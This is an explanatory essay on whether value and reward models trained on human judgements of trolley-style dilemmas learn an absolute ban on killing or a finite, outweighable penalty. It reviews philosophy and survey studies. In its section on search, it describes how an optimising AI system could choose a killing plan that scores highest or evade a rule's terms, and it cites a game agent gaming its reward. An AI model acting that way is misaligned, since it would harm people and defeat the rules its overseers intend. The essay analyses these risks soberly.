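# Can a value model learn from human judgements that killing innocents is forbidden?

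## What would it mean for a model to have learned a prohibition?

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which an agent can save some people only by killing or harming others. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the 1960s, and psychologists have put them to the public because people's answers do not follow simple arithmetic. Many people accept one death to save five in some cases and reject the same trade in others. Developers now train AI systems on large collections of human judgements, including moral ones, and a system trained this way picks up some pattern in how people judge killing. The pattern might be a prohibition, which is a rule against killing innocent people that holds even when breaking it would save more lives. It might also be a penalty, which a large enough benefit outweighs. Both can lead to the same judgement in every case that people usually discuss, so those cases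 may not show which one a system has learned.

### The trolley cases

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can steer only from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. In the second, a mob holds five hostages and demands a culprit for a crime, and a judge can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one person's death would save five. Foot observed that we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but most of us would be appalled at the judge's plan.

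In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a passer-by instead of the driver. In her switch case, the brakes have failed, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. If the passer-by does nothing, the trolley runs down five workmen. If he throws the switch, the trolley turns onto a side track and kills one workman. Thomson thought it was morally permissible for him to throw the switch.

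In the loop case, the side track curves round and rejoins the main line. A trolley sent down it would reach the five from the other direction, but the man on the side track is heavy enough for his body to stop it. Some people feel more uneasy about turning the trolley here. Thomson thought that an extra stretch of rail cannot make a major moral difference, and that the passer-by may still turn the trolley.

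In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the trolley track, beside a very heavy man who is leaning over the railing. The only way to stop the trolley is to push him onto the track, where his body would block it and he would die. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong.

### Doing and allowing, means and side effects

Foot explained her two stories by the difference between doing harm and allowing it, which means failing to stop a process that is already under way. She held that the duty not to injure people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. The tram driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would have to injure someone to help others, so the driver's case doesn't show that he should.

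Thomson's passer-by is a problem for this explanation. He can turn the switch and kill one person, or leave it alone and let five die. A surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy visitor for his organs also has to choose between killing one and letting five die. Everyone Thomson asked condemned the surgeon. If the passer-by may act and the surgeon may not, the distinction between doing and allowing cannot by itself explain the difference.

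The distinction between killing and letting die may still matter in trolley cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports a variant by the philosopher Frances Kamm with five people on each track. If killing were no worse than letting die, the passer-by could toss a coin to decide whether to turn the trolley, but it seems clear that he must not turn it. Kamm concludes that if turning the trolley onto one person is permissible, it is permissible despite being a killing. On that reading, a rule against doing harm also applies in the ordinary switch case, but something about the case overrides it.

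The other distinction is between harm intended as a means and harm foreseen as a side effect. According to the doctrine of double effect, which originated in Catholic moral theology, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. This distinction is independent of the one between doing and allowing harm. Someone can intend a harm he only allows, as when a man lets a child drown to inherit the child's money, or do a harm he doesn't intend, as when a driver accidentally kills a pedestrian.

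Thomson's test for whether an agent uses the victim is whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just before the agent acted. He could in the switch case, but not on the footbridge, where he needs the man's body to stop the trolley. He also needs the one person's body in the loop case, although there he only throws a switch. Moral theories that agree about the switch and the footbridge can therefore disagree about the loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that a theory that forbids using a person's body without consent condemns turning the trolley in the loop, while some rival theories allow it.

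Thomson, who allowed it, proposed instead that an agent may redirect an existing threat from many people to fewer, as long as the steps he takes do not themselves violate an important right of the victim. Under this rule, he may move a trolley to another track but may not shove a man off a bridge, because the shove itself violates such a right. In 2008 she changed her mind and argued that the passer-by may not turn the trolley even in the plain switch case.

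It is also hard to say when a harm counts as a means. Foot imagined cave explorers who escape a flood by dynamiting a fat man stuck in the exit, and then claim that they intended only to blast him out of the way and merely foresaw his death. She thought the claim ridiculous. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, there is still no account of how close a harm must be to the agent's aim to count as part of the plan. A model that learns from human verdicts inherits this uncertainty.

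### How judgements become scores

A value model is a function, fitted to human judgements, that scores a described act or outcome. Researchers collect these judgements in several formats. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, used two of them to study trolley problems in an indigenous village in Nicaragua. In one study, villagers had to say whether they would pull the lever or push the man. In another, they rated how acceptable the sacrifice was on a scale. In a third format, comparison, a person sees two acts, or two answers from an AI system, and picks the better one.

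Training is similar for all of them. The model takes a description and produces a number. The training procedure measures how far that number is from the human answer, adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, and moves to the next example. With ratings, the target is one person's rating or the average over several people. With forced choices, the score is used to predict how likely people are to say yes. With comparisons, the model only has to score the preferred item higher than the other. A reward model is a value model trained on people's comparisons of AI outputs. Developers then use it to train an AI system to produce outputs that score well.

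A model fitted to people's verdicts can't distinguish a refusal to kill on principle from a refusal out of fear, because the verdicts don't include the reasons behind them. Winking and Koster discuss an earlier study of the Yali of Papua, who rarely agreed to sacrifice one person to save five. The study's researchers attributed this largely to fear that the dead man's relatives would take revenge. If they were right, many of the Yali refused because of the consequences they expected, and their refusals had little to do with a ban on killing.

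The choice of cases limits what a model can learn just as much. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) generated dilemmas that varied whether a harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. Their 100 participants judged harm as a means somewhat less permissible than harm as a side effect, and avoidable harm less permissible than harm that would have happened anyway. Whether the agent acted or failed to act made no clear difference. The dilemmas involved only mild harms, such as closing a well-loved park for renovation, because the researchers had found that severe harms can mask other effects. A model trained on these ratings could learn the difference between means and side effects, but it would have no evidence about how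 many lives saved would justify a killing.

### Three rules that agree about one for five

Three kinds of rule could lie behind a refusal to push the man off the footbridge. An absolute prohibition holds no matter how large the benefit. In traditional Catholic applications of double effect, the ban on killing an innocent person as a means is absolute. A threshold prohibition holds only until the benefit passes some level, and Rawling's *Deontology* describes a threshold constraint similarly. A tunable penalty is a finite amount that the model subtracts from the act's benefits. Its size depends on the training data or on a setting that a developer chooses.

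We can tell a threshold prohibition from a tunable cost by keeping the act fixed and raising the kill-save ratio, the number of people saved for each person killed. A threshold prohibition might stop applying at 1,000 lives saved per killing. Under a tunable cost, an act's score could be the lives it saves, minus the lives it takes, minus an extra penalty for killing, with the act acceptable when the score is above zero.

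| Rule against killing one person | 2 saved | 5 saved | 100 saved | 1,000,000 saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Threshold prohibition, gives way at 1,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse | accept |
| Tunable cost, charge of 10 lives | refuse (−9) | refuse (−6) | accept (+89) | accept (+999,989) |
| Tunable cost, charge of 10,000 lives | refuse (−9,999) | refuse (−9,996) | refuse (−9,901) | accept (+989,999) |

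All four rows give the same verdict when five lives are at stake, so a tester who tries only the standard footbridge case cannot tell which rule a model has. Adding the switch case does not help, because if each rule covers only harm used as a means, all four permit throwing the switch and forbid the push, which matches the famous pair of verdicts.

Testing larger numbers distinguishes the absolute prohibition, since it alone still rules out killing to save a million people. It doesn't distinguish the threshold prohibition from the penalty of 10,000 lives, because those two rows match in every column. They differ in how acceptability changes before the killing becomes permissible. With a tunable penalty, each extra life saved makes the killing more acceptable, so the score rises steadily from −9,999 to −9,901 as the number saved goes from 2 to 100. Under a threshold prohibition, acceptability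 stays flat over that range and jumps only at the threshold.

Averaging human judgements can hide the sharp jump in each person's view. If a hundred people each forbid the killing until it would save some threshold number of lives, and that threshold is 10 for one person, 50 for another and 5,000 for another, the share who accept the killing will rise gradually with the number saved. A value model fitted to that share will rise gradually too. It will seem to treat the killing as a harm to be weighed against the lives saved, even though nobody in the sample reasons that way.

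Another test uses cases where the deaths at stake are themselves killings. Rawling explains that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, counts intentional killing as a bad thing to minimise, and so may hold that an agent must kill one innocent person when nothing else will stop others from killing many more. Someone who accepts a prohibition refuses. Thomson extended the test to the agent's own killings, with a surgeon who has poisoned his five patients and now repents. If he does not cut up the healthy visitor, he will have killed five people instead of one. She held that he still may not operate. The operation would score better under a penalty on the total number of killings, even if only the agent's own killings counted.

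### Scope and stringency

These tests separately probe a rule's scope, which is the set of acts it covers, and its stringency, which is how much benefit it takes to override it.

A model might learn a rule that covers every act of killing and no case of letting die, but gives way once an act saves two people for each one it kills. In Kamm's case with five people on each track, this rule forbids turning the trolley. It also permits a bystander to let five people die when he could save them only by killing five others. A tester who used only cases with equal numbers would find that the model distinguishes doing from allowing without error. In the footbridge case, however, the model recommends pushing one person to save five, because that ratio is well above its limit. Its rule has exactly the scope a strict opponent of killing would want, but almost no stringency.

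Human morality contains rules of this sort. Thomson imagined a passer-by who can work the switch only by taking a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track. She did not find it obvious that the passer-by may take it. Others told her that he clearly may, and she was prepared to agree because the man's claim to his file is minor. His right not to be thrown off a bridge is stronger, and Thomson described the difference as one of degree.

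The seriousness of violating a right is a poor guide to the right's stringency, or how hard it is to override. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, compared break-ins by the police with break-ins by ordinary citizens. The police need less justification to enter a home without permission, so the right against them is less stringent. Yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, the worse wrong. People's ratings of how wrong various killings were may therefore contain little information about what would have justified those killings.

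### Why a searching system makes the difference matter

If a model only labels cases, a finite penalty and a prohibition may produce the same labels for every case it is given. The difference matters once an AI system uses the model's scores to choose what to do, because the system compares many possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. Most plans that involve killing somebody will score badly. But such a plan can still score highest if the model assigns it a benefit sufficiently larger than the penalty, and the model may be wrong about that benefit. The more plans the system examines, the more likely it is to find one like this, perhaps among cases with huge stakes that nobody has judged.

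Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, conjectured that a system that learns by maximising a numerical reward fits most naturally with moral theories that also maximise something, and that it may be difficult to guarantee that such a system will respect rights. He cited an AI player in a boat-racing game that got a high score by going round in circles and never finished the race. He warned that maximising an objective that is almost right can still be disastrous.

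Other people can also search for cases that outweigh the penalty. Foot noted that if numbers alone settled the matter, a murderer known to keep his promises could make it our duty to kill one innocent person by threatening to kill two. If a model's penalty for killing is finite, he could outweigh it by threatening to kill more people.

No benefit can outweigh an absolute prohibition, but a system may still get around it by finding acts it doesn't cover. The legal scholar Leo Katz uses the word "avoision" for evading a rule by rearranging an act until it no longer fits the rule's terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of prohibitions based on intention think that such prohibitions invite avoision. A system that never accepts killing as a means, whatever the benefit, may still find plans in which the same people die as a side effect.

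## Do people themselves treat the ban on killing as absolute?

Most people do not treat the ban on killing as absolute, at least when they answer questionnaires. The more lives a killing would save, the more people approve of it, and a large majority approves once the number is high enough. A minority still calls the killing wrong when it would save billions of lives. Developers who pool such answers to train a value model are mixing judgements from people who follow different rules.

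### The same ranking in 42 countries

The largest set of answers to the trolley cases comes from the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to study the ethics of self-driving cars. Its "Classic" mode showed visitors the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order and asked what the man at the scene should do. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81% said he should turn the trolley in the switch case, 72% said so in the loop case, and 51% said he should push another man off the footbridge. The order was the same in every country.

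In the loop case the agent needs the man's body to stop the trolley, and approval is 9 points lower than in the switch case. On the footbridge the agent also has to use force on the man, and approval falls by another 21 points. So pushing the man seems to bother people more than using his body does. The comparison is rough, because many people find it hard to say whether the agent in the loop case intends the man's death or only foresees it. Still, a value model could learn from these answers a strong rule against pushing people and only a weak one against using them as a means.

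Countries differ widely in how many people accept sacrificing one person to save several. Participants in the United States were among the most willing in the West, and those in China and Japan were among the least willing in the East, so studies that compare only these countries probably exaggerate the gap between East and West. Awad and colleagues found more acceptance in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily form new relationships. The correlation was 0.67 for the switch case, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge.

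Their explanation is concern about reputation. Earlier studies in Western countries found that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, and a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace. A correlation between countries can't prove this explanation. If it is right, though, some refusals come from concern about reputation, much as the Yali's may have come from fear of revenge.

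All three cases trade one life for five, so we can learn little from them about how strict people consider the ban. We know only that about half of the participants would already push the man to save five.

### How approval rises with the number saved

In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied how many people were killed and how many were saved. In their first study, each of 110 participants read one version of a story in which Harry's plan to save people from a terrorist attack requires killing one or more bystanders. Participants rated their confidence that Harry should or should not go ahead from −5 to 5, and the researchers counted any rating above zero as approval. Approval was 27% for killing 99 people to save 100, 48% for killing one to save two, and 80% for killing one to save 100.

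Roughly 30 people or fewer read each version, so these shares are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 80% figure runs from 62% to 91%. Chance could explain the difference between 27% and 48%, although the average confidence ratings for those two versions differ reliably. The evidence for the rise from 48% to 80% is stronger.

Participants rated killing one person to save two higher than killing 99 to save 100, although both plans save one more person than they kill. This suggested that people attend to the ratio of killed to saved rather than the net number of lives. To check, Ryazanov and colleagues ran two more studies that kept the ratio at two saved for each person killed while increasing the numbers. One, with 135 participants, reused Harry's story. The other, with 129, used a story about Bob, who can destroy a missile heading for a house only by causing an explosion that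 will kill people standing in a field.

| Story | Killed | Saved | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry's plan (first study) | 99 | 100 | 27% |
| Harry's plan (first study) | 1 | 2 | 48% |
| Harry's plan (first study) | 1 | 100 | 80% |
| Harry's plan (ratio fixed) | 1 | 2 | 49% |
| Harry's plan (ratio fixed) | 10 | 20 | 48% |
| Harry's plan (ratio fixed) | 100 | 200 | 59% |
| Bob's missile (ratio fixed) | 1 | 2 | 80% |
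| Bob's missile (ratio fixed) | 10 | 20 | 80% |
| Bob's missile (ratio fixed) | 100 | 200 | 77% |

When the ratio of people killed to people saved was fixed, approval did not reliably change with the net number saved. A tunable penalty for each victim fits this result better than one for each act of killing, because doubling both the killed and the saved then leaves the verdict unchanged. Suppose instead that a model subtracts 10 lives for an act of killing, however many people the act kills. It would reject killing one person to save two, with a score of −9, but accept killing 100 to save 200, with a score of +90. The participants' answers showed no such jump. This evidence is limited, because these two studies were large enough to detect only a medium or large effect of the net number saved.

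About half of the participants in the table let Harry kill one person to save two, but 80% let Bob do it, a difference the researchers were not looking for. Ryazanov and colleagues relate it to the concrete detail in Bob's story, because earlier studies had found people more willing to act in concrete situations. Another possible explanation is that only Harry uses his victim by Thomson's test, since he needs the bystander to die, whereas Bob could destroy the missile just as well if the field were empty. The stories differ in both respects, so we can't tell which one explains the results. A developer who pooled the answers to both stories would get a single penalty for killing that fits neither well.

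### When the deaths or the rescue are uncertain

The outcomes of real decisions are rarely certain, so the same team added probabilities to Bob's story. In one study of 616 participants, the rescue was always certain but the probability of the deaths varied. Among participants who read that the rocket would certainly kill one person to save five, 86% approved. Among those who read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 people to save five, which is also one expected death, 92% approved. Across all versions, the probability of the deaths made no reliable difference when the expected number of deaths was the same. Approval rose with the number of people saved per expected death, from 72% at 1.25 to 74% at two and 88% at five.

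The result was different when the killing was certain but the danger was not. Here 603 participants read that the missile had between a 1% and a 100% chance of hitting the people it threatened. The researchers again kept the expected number of lives saved the same by putting more people in danger when the chance was low. Approval was 84% when the missile was sure to hit and 40% when it had a 1% chance. Killing four people to save five from certain death had 72% approval, while killing four to spare 500 people a 1% risk of death, which also saves five lives on average, had 27%.

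A value model that weights both lives lost and lives saved by their probabilities would therefore match people's judgements about actions that might kill someone, but not their judgements about killing someone for an uncertain chance of saving others. People want to be fairly sure of the benefit before they accept a certain death. An AI system without this caution would be more likely to favour plans that are certain to kill someone but offer a huge, unlikely benefit.

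Even the finding about risky killings depends on how researchers ask the question. *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, by Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues, describes an experiment with two plans for saving two people, one that would certainly kill a bystander and one with a 25% chance of killing four. People who rated only one plan were about equally confident in it whichever plan they saw, but people who had to choose between the plans preferred to spread the risk over four bystanders. A developer who collects comparisons to train a reward model would therefore see a clear preference that ratings would not show.

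Nelkin and colleagues also found that people care where a risk starts and ends. Participants thought that Harry should raise four bystanders' risk of death from 0% to 25% to save two people, but should not raise it from 75% to 100% to do the same, although each increase adds one expected death. They seem to give special weight to making a death certain, and the researchers say that existing moral theories don't explain why.

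### Choosing how many civilians to kill

Most sacrificial dilemmas offer two options, so people who prefer a middle course can't choose it. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, wrote a dilemma that includes intermediate options. Two countries are at war, and country A is certain to win. If it fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die and almost no civilians. If it bombs the enemy's cities until 4 million civilians are dead, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also stop bombing at any point in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants had to say how country A should end the war.

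The 1,745 participants, all US adults, answered 21 versions with different numbers, in which each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. In these versions, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. Participants then answered all 21 again with one detail changed, so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

In at least one of their two rounds, 71% of participants chose to kill some, but not all, of the civilians they could have killed. These compromises were rarely slips, since people who made them did so 8.8 times on average, even though only 15 of the 21 versions had a middle option. Participants also saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

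Guzmán and colleagues then fitted a formula to the average answers. It scores an outcome by the number of civilians spared, *c*, and the number of soldiers saved, *s*, with a weight α for civilians and 1 − α for soldiers. A further parameter sets how strongly the answers respond to the exchange rate between the two groups. Its fitted value was very close to 2, and with exactly 2 the formula becomes

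score = √(α*c*) + √((1 − α)*s*)

When neither group was willing, α was 0.61, so civilians counted for more than soldiers. It rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. Because of the square roots, each further soldier saved raises the score by less than the one before, and each further civilian killed lowers it by more. For the war with 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers at risk, just under 2 million civilians are killed and about 2.9 million soldiers are saved in the highest-scoring outcome. When each civilian death saves seven soldiers, 82% of the civilians are killed in the highest-scoring outcome.

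The researchers also tested whether each person's answers were consistent. Suppose someone chooses to spare 2 million civilians and save 2 million soldiers when she could have spared no civilians and saved 6 million soldiers. Later she is offered the same compromise, but chooses to spare no civilians and save 5 million soldiers. If saving more soldiers is never worse, no single ranking of outcomes can produce both choices, because the first puts the compromise above saving 6 million soldiers and the second puts it below saving 5 million. Economists call the general form of this test the generalised axiom of revealed preference, and it also detects contradictions across a chain of several choices.

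A person could break the axiom up to 152 times over the 21 versions, and someone answering at random would typically break it 61 times. In the basic version of the war, 71% of all participants never broke it, and among those who compromised the figure was 59%. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have a mental system for weighing moral values against each other.

The test is easier to pass than it appears from those numbers, so an individual's consistent answers do not prove that the person weighed anything. Someone who always killed half of the available civilians would also pass, apart from the effects of rounding, because she would be choosing as if to maximise civilians spared multiplied by soldiers saved. That habit can't explain the whole pattern, because it ignores the exchange rate, and participants on average responded to it.

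Someone who never kills a civilian is perfectly consistent too, but at most 21% of participants refused every time. Across both rounds, 367 participants (21%) always gave the same extreme answer, but they include both people who always spared all the civilians and people who always kept total deaths as low as possible. A few more may have refused to bomb civilians who opposed the war but made an exception for those who supported it.

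### People who say that no benefit is enough

Philosophers often test a prohibition by imagining a catastrophe in which obeying it would lead to the loss of a city or a nation. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral Dilemmas and Moral Rules*, asked people whether an action in such a case breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong all things considered. In one version, a virus will kill billions of people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) reports that 68% of participants said that pushing him breaks a moral rule, but only 24% said that it was wrong all things considered.

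At least 44% must therefore have thought that the push breaks a rule but is not wrong. This is close to a threshold prohibition, which remains a rule even when something overrides it. A dataset with one label for "wrong" can't record that distinction. A model trained on such labels will seem much stricter if annotators take the question to be about rules than if they take it to be about what to do, all things considered. The 24% are the most likely to treat the prohibition as absolute, though some may not have believed that the push would save billions.

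Bartels tested a much smaller increase in the number of people in danger. He gave 71 students 14 dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby whose noise will lead soldiers to a group of hidden villagers. On a scale from 0 for a firm no to 1 for a firm yes, the average answer was 0.45 when six people were in danger and 0.54 when 20 were. It fell to 0.37 when the text described the harm more vividly, such as the baby struggling to breathe. Students who agreed more strongly with principles such as "one should never psychologically or physically harm another person" were less willing to make the sacrifice, but the correlation was modest, at −0.32. The baby dilemma is an awkward test of a ban on killing, because the soldiers would kill the baby along with everyone else.

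Some people say they would not accept certain harms for any benefit. Psychologists who study protected values ask participants about a harm, such as causing the extinction of fish species. Participants say whether it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or not acceptable "no matter how great the benefits". Those who pick the second answer have a protected value for fish species. In an earlier experiment that Bartels describes, opening a dam would save 20 species upstream and kill two downstream. People with a protected value were less willing to open it, and some would not cause the loss of even one species to save the 20.

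Protected values looked less absolute when Bartels examined them more closely. He described officials who had to decide, for example, whether to give 600 children a vaccine that would kill 480 of them, when all 600 would otherwise die of a disease. One official worked out the numbers and went ahead. Another refused to kill any children and let the disease take its course. Forty-four students judged these decisions one at a time on a scale from 1 to 8. They gave the harmful action an average of 5.39 on topics where they had no protected value and 4.30 on topics where they had one, meaning they had said that no benefit could justify the harm. But on those protected topics they gave inaction only 4.07, so they did not clearly prefer the official who refused to cause the harm.

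About two months later, 32 of the students returned and judged both officials side by side. They now rated the harmful action well above inaction on all seven topics, whether or not they had a protected value. Seeing the two outcomes together apparently made them notice the difference in deaths. Reward models learn from comparisons, so they could learn a weaker prohibition than the same people express when they judge an act alone. But the study was small, and most of its topics, such as fish, trees and jobs, did not involve killing people.

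### Thresholds, weighing and alarms

Ryazanov and colleagues think their results fit threshold deontology, the view that killing is forbidden unless it would save enough lives. Philosophers who defend this view usually have catastrophes in mind. If the participants hold it, many of them have much lower thresholds, somewhere between two and 100 lives saved for each person killed.

The answers about Harry's plan rule out the possibility that everyone either forbids all killing or wants to save as many lives as possible. Strict opponents of killing would reject all three plans and people who maximise lives would approve of all three, so if everyone fell into one of these groups, approval would be about the same each time. But it rose from 27% to 80%. Allowing for the small samples, about half of the participants must have been responding to the numbers.

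Even without a threshold, approval would rise with the number of lives saved if each person weighed those lives against a penalty for killing and the size of the penalty varied between people. Nelkin and colleagues discuss one theory of this kind, rights consequentialism, which counts a death by killing as worse than a natural death. They point out that the terrorists in Harry's story are killers too. Someone who merely wanted fewer killings should therefore approve of killing one person to prevent two killings, just as he approves of killing one to prevent 100, but participants did not treat those plans alike. This is an objection to a penalty on all killings, but not to a penalty only on killings the agent commits himself, which 100 lives could easily outweigh when two could not.

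Responses to the war dilemma pose a problem for the simplest kind of threshold. Within each version, every civilian death saves the same number of soldiers. If that number is below a person's threshold, she should kill no civilians, and if it is above, she has no obvious reason to stop partway. Yet most participants did stop partway. A defender of thresholds can fairly answer that passing the threshold only makes killing permissible, so a person may still choose to kill fewer. But this doesn't explain why people chose the number of deaths they did, or why their choice changed with the number of soldiers saved per death. A weighing system in which each further death counts for more explains both.

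A model that weighs lives against each other accounts less well for people who refuse to kill civilians. Guzmán and colleagues can represent a person who always spares civilians by giving soldiers' lives a weight of zero. This reproduces the person's choices in the war dilemma but misrepresents the values of most opponents of bombing civilians, who presumably care whether soldiers live and would want to save them if no civilian had to die for it.

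The psychologist Joshua Greene explains refusals differently, with a two-process account. The thought of harming someone sets off an emotional alarm against doing it, while we use slower, conscious reasoning to add up the costs and benefits. The alarm explains why people reject the push and accept the switch. Brain scans gave the account some support. Bartels reports that Greene and his colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered "personal" harms such as the push. Greene and the psychologist Fiery Cushman later suggested that the alarm is non-negotiable, meaning that people can't weigh it against other values. They called this idea speculative and asked for tests of it.

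Guzmán and colleagues designed the war dilemma to test this. If the alarm forbids killing any civilian and reasoning favours the fewest total deaths, neither process should ever lead someone to choose killing half of the civilians. People might pick a middle option by mistake, but mistakes would be rare and would make their answers inconsistent. People compromised often and mostly consistently, which is strong evidence against a non-negotiable alarm in this case.

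It is less clear whether these findings count against an alarm in the footbridge case. Greene's alarm responds to harm that is close and physical, and a question about how one foreign country should bomb another is neither. Guzmán and colleagues expected the bombing of civilians to trigger an alarm because it caused moral outrage in the Second World War, but that outrage may have depended on seeing the results. Bartels's students became less willing to sacrifice someone when they read a more vivid description, so emotion evidently has some influence.

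Other findings suggest that emotion isn't the whole explanation. Nichols and Mallon found that people still judge the switch and footbridge cases differently in versions with little emotional force, and they attribute the difference to moral rules. Nelkin and colleagues add that it would be odd if we used one mental system to judge killing one person to save two and another to judge killing one to save five. They also cite an experiment in which Rosas and colleagues (2019) timed people's answers as the case for killing grew stronger. People answered quickly when the case was very weak or very strong and slowly in between, as one would expect if they were weighing considerations and took longer when these nearly balanced. If approving of a killing always took slow reasoning, people would have been slow to approve even when the case was very strong. But some of the cases also differed in other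 ways, such as whether the participant was among the people in danger.

On balance, the evidence suggests that most people are reluctant to kill but weigh that reluctance against the benefits, and that vivid description can strengthen it. A minority may refuse to kill whatever the benefits. The evidence doesn't show whether each person has a fixed threshold or becomes gradually more willing as the benefits grow.

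### Small samples, imaginary victims and averages

Few of these studies had samples close to representative of the public. Awad and colleagues had an enormous sample, but it consisted of people who chose to visit a website, and about a third were young men with a college education. Bartels's participants were students. Ryazanov's and Guzmán's teams both recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks for small payments.

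Nobody in the studies had to kill anyone. The studies also asked participants to accept facts they would doubt in real life, such as that a plan will certainly work. Ryazanov and colleagues cite evidence that people often replace such certainties with lower probabilities of their own. Participants were reluctant to kill when the rescue was uncertain, so some apparent opposition to killing may be doubt that the rescue would work.

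The most serious problem is that averages can hide the rule each person follows. Guzmán and colleagues had 42 answers from each participant, but the weight of 0.61 comes from averages that combine the compromisers with people who always refused and people who always minimised deaths. Ryazanov's participants each judged only one version, so the three shares for Harry's plan can't reveal any individual's threshold. To find one, researchers would have to ask the same person about the same killing at many ratios. For a model to learn it, developers would have to keep that person's answers separate in training.

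## How can a learner infer a rule against doing harm from a few examples?

A learner can sometimes work out which acts a rule covers from a few examples of wrongdoing. People who hear of a single forbidden act tend to conclude that the rule bans causing an outcome but doesn't require anyone to prevent it. Researchers disagree about whether this tendency is innate or comes from statistical reasoning, and the answer affects how much of it a value model could pick up from data. Neither side explains how a learner finds out how much benefit would justify breaking the rule.

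### The argument that part of morality is innate

*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites research on conversations between parents and young children that suggests children seldom hear explicit moral rules. When they do, it is usually a bare "no!" or "don't!". Yet children as young as three have a subtle understanding of rules, often without anyone telling them which cases a rule leaves out.

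Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, argued that children can infer such a rule from a few examples because part of their moral knowledge is innate. His argument has the same form as the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument about language. People can judge cases they have never met before, so their minds must contain rules that generate the judgements. Children hear too little to work those rules out from experience, so some of the rules, or the principles behind them, must be innate.

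Mikhail explains people's judgements of the trolley cases mainly by two legal rules. One forbids intentional battery, which is harmful contact without consent, and the other is the principle of double effect. Together they forbid the push, which is a battery used as a means, and can permit throwing the switch. Mikhail thinks people know these rules tacitly, as speakers know grammar. He claimed only "modest support" for an innate moral faculty and called none of the evidence conclusive.

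A value model has no innate morality. If Mikhail is right that children rely on theirs to learn moral rules, developers who give a model the same examples as a child would have to supply what it lacks in another way. If children instead work the rules out from examples, a model might be able to do the same.

### Why examples favour a narrow rule

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argued that a learner can infer a moral rule from little evidence. They relied on the size principle, which psychologists also use to explain how people learn the meanings of words. According to this principle, when several rules fit the examples, the examples most strongly support the rule that covers the fewest cases.

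*Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) explains the principle with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random, keeps it hidden and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of her dice could have produced these rolls, but a ten-sided die would probably have shown a higher number at some point. Each result is 10/6 times as likely on a six-sided die as on a ten-sided one, so the 12 results together are (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely.

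The same reasoning applies to a rule about harm. Suppose that "do not cause X" covers 10 kinds of case, and that "do not cause or allow X" covers those 10 and 10 more. A learner hears five examples of violations, and all five are cases of causing X. If the narrow rule is the real one, and the speaker picks violations at random, each example had a 1 in 10 chance of coming up. Under the wide rule the chance was 1 in 20. The ratio for all five is

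(1/10)⁵ ÷ (1/20)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32

The five examples favour the narrow rule by 32 to 1. A learner who first thought the two rules equally likely should now be 97% sure of the narrow one. She can infer this without being told that allowing X is acceptable, because if the rule covered allowing, at least one of the examples would probably have been a case of it. A single reliable example of someone breaking the rule by allowing X would reverse her conclusion, because the narrow rule doesn't cover that case.

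*Rational rules* (Nichols, 2021) developed this into a general theory of moral learning. According to May, the theory explains the distinction between means and side effects in the same way. A child might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm and foresee that the classmate will cry. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a learner who hears only of intended harms should infer a rule against intending them. A learner with no innate principle of double effect could therefore, in principle, arrive at a rule that forbids the push and permits the switch.

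### What people infer from a few violations

The experiments in the 2016 paper gave people examples of violations and then asked about new cases, as the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes in *Learning social rules* (2016), on his blog Judgment Misguided. When the examples showed someone causing an outcome by acting, participants extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes. They applied it to failures to prevent an outcome only when the examples included such failures. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) notes that one example of a person intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer the narrow rule, which covers acts but not omissions.

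This fits the size principle, but it would also fit an innate preference for rules about acts. In the calculation above, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, which is weak support for a confident conclusion. A better test would be to vary the relative sizes of the two rules and check whether people's conclusions change with them.

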